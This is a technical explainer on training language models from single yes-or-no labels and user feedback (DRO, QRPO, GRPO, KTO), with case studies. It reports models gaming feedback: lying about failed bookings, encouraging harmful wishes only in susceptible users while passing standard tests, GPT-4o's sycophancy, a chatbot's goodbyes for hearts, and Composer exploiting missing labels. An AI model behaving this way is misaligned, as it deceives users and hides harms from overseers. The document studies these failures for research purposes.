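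A test that changed only DRO is better evidence for the baseline. Using a single value for the whole batch, instead of one per prompt, lowered the smaller model's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%, after a shorter training run. The win rate was much lower, at 55.5%, when the policy and the value shared one network. DRO therefore needs a second large network during training, a substantial burden that KTO and BCO avoid.

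The evidence is also limited because the experiments used one dataset and models that were small even in 2024. The same prompt could appear with several responses, which makes V(x) easier to learn than it would be from user feedback. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their 2025 comparison, partly because it had no open implementation.

### Setting the prompt term to zero

*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) trains on single labels without a value network. It codes an accepted response as 1 and a rejected one as 0, converts the implicit reward to the same scale, and minimizes the difference between the two. If the conversion uses the logistic function and the difference is measured by cross-entropy, this method is the same as BCO without its shift.

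UNA assumes that Z(x) is 1, so the prompt term is zero for every prompt. DPO can safely make the same assumption because pairs contain no information about the level of the rewards, whereas single labels do. Suppose β is 1 and people accept every response to an easy prompt 90% of the time. UNA's loss is lowest when each implicit reward equals the log-odds of acceptance, 2.20, which would require every response to become nine times as likely. On a hard prompt where people accept every response 20% of the time, every response would have to become a quarter as likely. The best policy would leave the response probabilities unchanged for both prompts, because no response to either prompt is better than another.

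The experiments did not expose this problem, because the researchers made their yes-or-no labels by splitting pairs, which gave each prompt one accepted and one rejected response. Results on these labels were mixed, although the researchers conclude that UNA outperforms KTO. UNA did better on all seven benchmarks with a Mistral model but worse on five of the seven with both Llama and Qwen models. Training on numerical scores instead of yes-or-no labels usually improved the results, but that version also used a learning rate six times as high.

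### Choosing a reward with a known prompt term

Matrenok and colleagues use the same squared loss as DRO but change the reward so that they can calculate Z(x) exactly. Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), replaces a response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z(x) is always β × (exp(1/β) − 1). When β is 0.1, β log Z(x) is 0.77, so training aims to make a response more likely than under the reference policy only if it scores at least as high as 77% of the reference policy's responses.

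Developers can estimate the shares by scoring a few of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, and the best models used only one or three per prompt. After training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO, while a Mistral model scored 38.8% with both.

The method works best with a detailed score, such as a reward model's. With accept-or-reject labels, every accepted response would get a 1 and every rejected response the prompt's rejection rate. Z(x) would then depend on that rate, which developers would still have to estimate for each prompt.

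### Using the average of a group

If a prompt has several labelled responses, their average label can serve as its baseline. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times, and a program labels the final answers 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average, 0.75, leaves 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. Researchers call these numbers advantages, and training raises the probability of the three correct responses and lowers that of the incorrect one in proportion to them. A term that depends only on the prompt would add the same amount to all four labels and to their average, so it cancels out of the advantages.

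Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses this baseline. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its R1 reasoning models. PPO normally trains a separate value network to supply a baseline. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average reward, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. Unlike DRO, GRPO samples new responses from the policy during training, so an imperfect baseline does less harm.

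The usual form of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the labels. In the example this is 0.43, which gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the division changes each prompt's weight from the square of the standard deviation to the standard deviation itself. In a large group, the weight more than triples at a 90% success rate, from 0.09 to 0.30, but doubles at a 50% success rate, from 0.25 to 0.50. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore count for relatively more. On a dataset of about 216,000 mathematics problems, the division raised these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

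### Groups without disagreement

When all the labels in a group are the same, each one equals the average, so every advantage is zero. A group of eight correct answers shows that a problem is easy for the model, but subtracting the average removes this information. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set of 190 problems on which a model had got all 512 attempts right or all 512 wrong. During training on these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates.

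If the success rate is p, all G responses get the same label with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 43% when p is 0.9, 17% when p is 0.2 and less than 1% when p is 0.5. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal on their mathematics dataset. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that initially solved only 0.08% of its problems, so 99.4% of groups would have contained only wrong answers. A different prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to contain both labels.

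The problem can return as training succeeds, because the model starts to answer more prompts correctly on every attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends tracking the share of groups without disagreement from the first step. The DAPO method discards these groups and samples others, which takes extra computation. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a way to keep training on such groups by deriving advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

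### Back to comparisons between pairs

Subtracting the group's average has the same effect as comparing every accepted response with every rejected one. Let s₁ to s₄ be the gradients of the four responses' log probabilities. The update in the example is then proportional to

0.25 s₁ + 0.25 s₂ + 0.25 s₃ − 0.75 s₄

= 0.25 (s₁ − s₄) + 0.25 (s₂ − s₄) + 0.25 (s₃ − s₄)

Each bracket raises the probability of one correct response and lowers that of the incorrect one, as DPO's gradient does for a pair. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) similarly rewrites GRPO as a contrast between correct and incorrect responses plus a KL penalty. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO and DPO use the same differences between responses and vary only in the positive weights they give those differences.

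DPO and GRPO can still lead to different policies because they weight pairs differently. DPO gives a pair less weight as the implicit reward gap between its responses grows, while GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight. The proof also leaves out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the comparison with pairs by reducing GRPO's groups to two responses. A group then provides a signal only if one response is correct and the other is not, in which case the correct one gets an advantage of 1 and the incorrect one gets −1. Two labels give a very poor estimate of a prompt's success rate, but the errors average out over many groups. On a prompt with a 90% success rate, a correct response is paired with an incorrect one only 10% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.1. At a 20% success rate, it is 0.8. Subtracting the true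 success rate from a reward of 1 would give the same numbers. On reasoning tasks, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth as many responses and 21% of the training time.

DRO can drop the value network by replacing V(x) with its best value for the current policy. The loss then becomes the variance, within each prompt, of the reward minus the implicit reward. Estimating this variance also takes at least two responses per prompt, and with exactly two the loss has the same form as IPO's. Richemond and colleagues tried estimating the variance across different prompts instead, but this performed worse than using a value network.

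The group average works well with automatic checkers because a checker applies the same standard to every response. To use it with chatbot users, they would have to label several responses to the same prompt, and subtracting the average would not remove differences between users' thresholds for accepting a response.

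## What happens when user labels are optimised

In most experiments on single labels, researchers derived the labels from pairs or ratings, but a few companies have trained deployed systems on their own users' reactions.

### More hearts, less helpful answers

Han and colleagues chose to train Meta's chatbot on hearts because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. A ten-point rise in the rate at which a user gave hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

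The heart classifier's ROC area of 0.85 could partly reflect which conversations attract hearts, so a second test is more convincing. The team scored ten candidate models on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between each model's average score and the change in the rate of hearts when users tried that model. A classifier that used only the prompt would have given all ten models the same average, so the correlation must come from differences between their responses.

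The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored highest. The team trained three versions of the policy that differed only in the weight given to the hearts reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
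|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since about one message in a thousand gets a heart, a 28% increase means only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this increase and 1% to 19% for the smaller one.

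The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero is arbitrary, so the percentage losses that Han and colleagues report (4% and 16%) mean little. The differences between scores are more informative, because all three versions answered the same test prompts. A difference of 0.25 implies that people would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time, and a difference of 0.07 implies about 52%.

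The heart classifier also gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. The team therefore considered it useful mainly for improving tone, and the trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

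### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often press the heart to close a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This could happen even if the word had no effect. Suppose that 0.2% of messages sent when the user is leaving get a heart, twice the average rate, whatever their wording. If the chatbot says "bye" only in those messages, messages containing the word will also get hearts at twice the average rate.

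The classifier caused harm by attributing the effect of a user's departure to the words of the response. The departure is a fact about the prompt, and on its own it would have done no harm. Training compared four responses to the same prompt, so a prompt term would have added the same amount to each score. When a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, one high-scoring response said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes.

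Users also give each heart to a single message. A response that asks a follow-up question keeps the conversation going, so any heart the user gives at the end goes to a later message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

This could inflate the measured gain. If 1% of ten-message conversations end with a heart, the rate is 0.1% per message. Ending the same conversations after eight messages would raise it to 0.125%, a 25% increase with no additional hearts. Hearts per conversation would be a better measure. The word "bye" explains little of the gain. If responses containing it still got twice the average number of hearts, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would raise the heart rate by only about 2%.

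Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two rewards. A cheerful goodbye would then receive no reward when the user wanted an answer.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found it excessively flattering, and four days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such inappropriate agreement or flattery is usually called sycophancy.

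The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's shorter, earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

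The effect of adding a reward depends on its weight. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The flattering answer scores higher overall once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the total weight. OpenAI's account includes neither the weights nor any results with the thumbs reward removed, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs reward contributed.

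Memory may have contributed separately. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The test involved no retraining, so the increase did not require new feedback.

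OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's user tests normally include side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so pairwise choices were evidently not enough to stop the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

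### When a code suggestion is worth showing

Cursor, a code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained this model in 2025 on accepted and rejected suggestions. Their simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

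0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing the suggestion is therefore positive only when p is above 25%. More generally, if the reward is a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b / (a + b). A developer who thinks an unwanted suggestion is more distracting can raise b. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

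Deciding whether to show a suggestion requires an absolute estimate of how likely it is to be accepted, which pairwise comparisons cannot provide. Suppose the two best suggestions at some point in the code have acceptance probabilities of 15% and 10%. A comparison would identify the better one, but the editor should show neither. The 0.25 baseline represents the value of leaving the programmer alone, so using the same number for every prompt is reasonable. Adding a constant to all three rewards would change nothing, but adding 0.25 only to the rewards for shown suggestions would make any suggestion with a chance of acceptance worth showing.

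The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming the model had as many opportunities to make them. So nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were ones programmers would have rejected.

The method needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor repeatedly releases new versions and collects reactions to them. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it has plenty of data. Its labels are also more complete than hearts, because a programmer either accepts a visible suggestion or doesn't. But the labels still depend on the programmer. In 2022, GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. One of the filter's 11 inputs was whether the programmer had accepted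 the previous suggestion, which gives some indication of their current acceptance threshold.

### Exploiting missing labels

Cursor extended the approach in 2026 to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

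Two problems arose because some behaviour never received a negative label. At first, the team discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Training then favoured invalid calls on tasks the model was likely to fail, because a valid attempt that failed received a penalty and an invalid call did not. Counting invalid calls as failures fixed this. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

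The Composer team argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That condition may fail when users can't recognise a bad response. Programmers soon notice missing edits, but a person who receives flattering advice may never discover that it was bad.

Missing clicks pose a milder problem for Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with over 150 million monthly users. It suggests what a user might ask next, and many people ignore suggestions whatever their quality. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, train the suggestion model with a version of KTO that weights each record by the user's usual click rate, u:

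weight of a click = 1 − α tanh((u − 0.07) / s)

weight of a non-click = 1 + α tanh((u − 0.07) / s)

Here α limits the adjustment, s measures how much click rates vary between users, and tanh ranges from −1 to 1. For someone who clicks often, ignoring a suggestion counts as stronger evidence against it. For someone who rarely clicks, a click counts for more and a non-click for less. The full method also gives extra weight to suggestions that operate the phone, and it increased clicks in tests with real users.

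The click rate is a rough stand-in for the user's threshold, because it can be low either when a person dislikes suggestions or when they have received bad ones. In the second case, the formula discounts the non-clicks that show which suggestions were bad.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when some users approve of harmful responses. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which also rated its responses. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as accepted and the worst-rated as rejected, trained the model with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

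| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a flight, hotel, meal or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
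| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

In the first version, all users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The prompt included a short profile of the user, and the result held even when the profile did not describe susceptible users as gullible.

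The formula for the best policy explains why such a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful response earns 1 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and −1 from everyone else. If the prompts did not distinguish the two groups, the average reward would be −0.96 and training would discourage the response. But the best policy depends on the reward for each prompt separately. When the prompt reveals the group, the response has a reward of 1 on some prompts and −1 on others, and the size of the minority affects only how much data there is to learn from. On a service where users rate 1% of messages, the minority would provide about 20,000 ratings in 100 million messages.

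Williams and colleagues tried two remedies.

1. They mixed in safety data from existing preference datasets. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. One likely reason is that the added records concerned other prompts, so they did not change what susceptible users rewarded.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, and the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

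Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. With 2% of users susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the test scores without fixing the therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests could conclude that the problem had gone away.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers concede that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small fraction of real users give feedback of this kind. They attribute the harm to imperfect feedback rather than to KTO, and training the model to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results in early trials. Collecting pairs would not remove this cause, because a susceptible user who compared two responses would choose the encouraging one, and DPO would make it more likely.

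Who gives the feedback matters more. Paid annotators usually judge conversations that contain no information about them, so a model cannot learn to treat one annotator differently from another and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

### Sycophancy in pairwise data

Human choices between two responses can also favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They then fitted a logistic regression to the feature differences, much as a Bradley-Terry reward model does. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than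 about six percentage points.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI comparisons, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still won 45% of the time. The comparison with brief corrections overstates how much the reward model favours agreement, because the false responses were also more detailed.

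The type of agreement also matters. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Comforting someone is often appropriate, so preferring it does not necessarily reward sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement on a larger scale. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the claim equally.

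| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | More agreeable response's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is harmless. When the user's factual claim was valid, people in the first two datasets preferred the more agreeable response 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote, but only 3 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, people favoured the less agreeable response by 2 points.

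These differences count against the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery. All three datasets consist of comparisons, so the differences must come from something other than the format, such as the annotators, their instructions or the mix of prompts and responses. However, even appropriate agreement can mislead a reward model if most of the users' claims in the data are valid, because the model may learn to favour agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest checking how often the user was right and rebalancing the data accordingly.

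### How optimization amplifies a small bias

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition for when optimisation makes agreement more common. For a prompt containing a false claim, they divide the reference policy's responses into those that agree with the claim and those that don't. Agreement is more common in the optimal policy than in the reference policy exactly when the average of exp(r(x, y) / β) is higher for the agreeing responses. A reward term that depends only on the prompt multiplies both averages by the same number, so it doesn't affect the condition.

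Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing response over a correction 59% of the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(59/41), or 0.36. If every agreeing response has the same reward and every other response has a reward 0.36 lower, the best policy agrees 38% of the time when β is 1 and 94% when β is 0.1. If the reference policy never agreed with false claims, the same gap would have no effect.

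Agreement can increase even when corrections have a higher average reward. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 1% of agreeing responses have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Corrections have a much higher average reward, but with β at 0.25, the average of exp(r / β) is about 55 for corrections and 1,628 for agreeing responses. A few very persuasive false answers are therefore enough to increase agreement.

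Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level. In the first example, the penalty is 0.36. They prove that, of all policies that meet this limit, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. The method requires developers to identify false claims and the responses that endorse them, which is difficult in subjects without clear facts.

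Their theory covers any reward, including one learned from single labels. In the experiments with Claude 2's reward model, stronger optimization increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The theory allows this mixed result when the reward favours agreement on only some prompts.

### Which faults a second response would fix

If the same user compared two responses to one prompt, the end of the conversation would affect both equally, so its effect would cancel out, just as the user's acceptance threshold does. A user who had just said hello would be unlikely to choose a goodbye over a reply. Every response in a comparison is also judged, so a broken tool call would be too, as long as the developer kept the record.

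A user comparing two responses has the same beliefs, wishes and information as one accepting or rejecting a single response. Someone who can't see that a booking failed may prefer the response that falsely confirms it, and someone who wants reassurance may choose flattery. Changing the format does not correct these judgments. Correcting them takes a judge with more information, a verdict given after the consequences are known, or a separate reward for accuracy.

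Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied both kinds of signal at Anthropic. They used Claude to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming their story of being persecuted or writing messages for them to send to a partner. In more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs feedback, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion more favourably than average.

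The researchers then used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts. This did not change the share of harmful responses much.

The contrast does not prove that comparisons are safer than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from different people discussing different things, and users who seek validation may rate more generously. The pattern held within each subject area, so topic alone is unlikely to explain it, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. The preference model compared responses to the same prompt, but its training also used different data and explicit goals besides user approval.

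The thumbs data also shows a limit of relying on user ratings, since users may not penalize harms they haven't noticed. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice against their own values, often with regret. Ratings were above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, and these users gave no sign of having noticed any harm.
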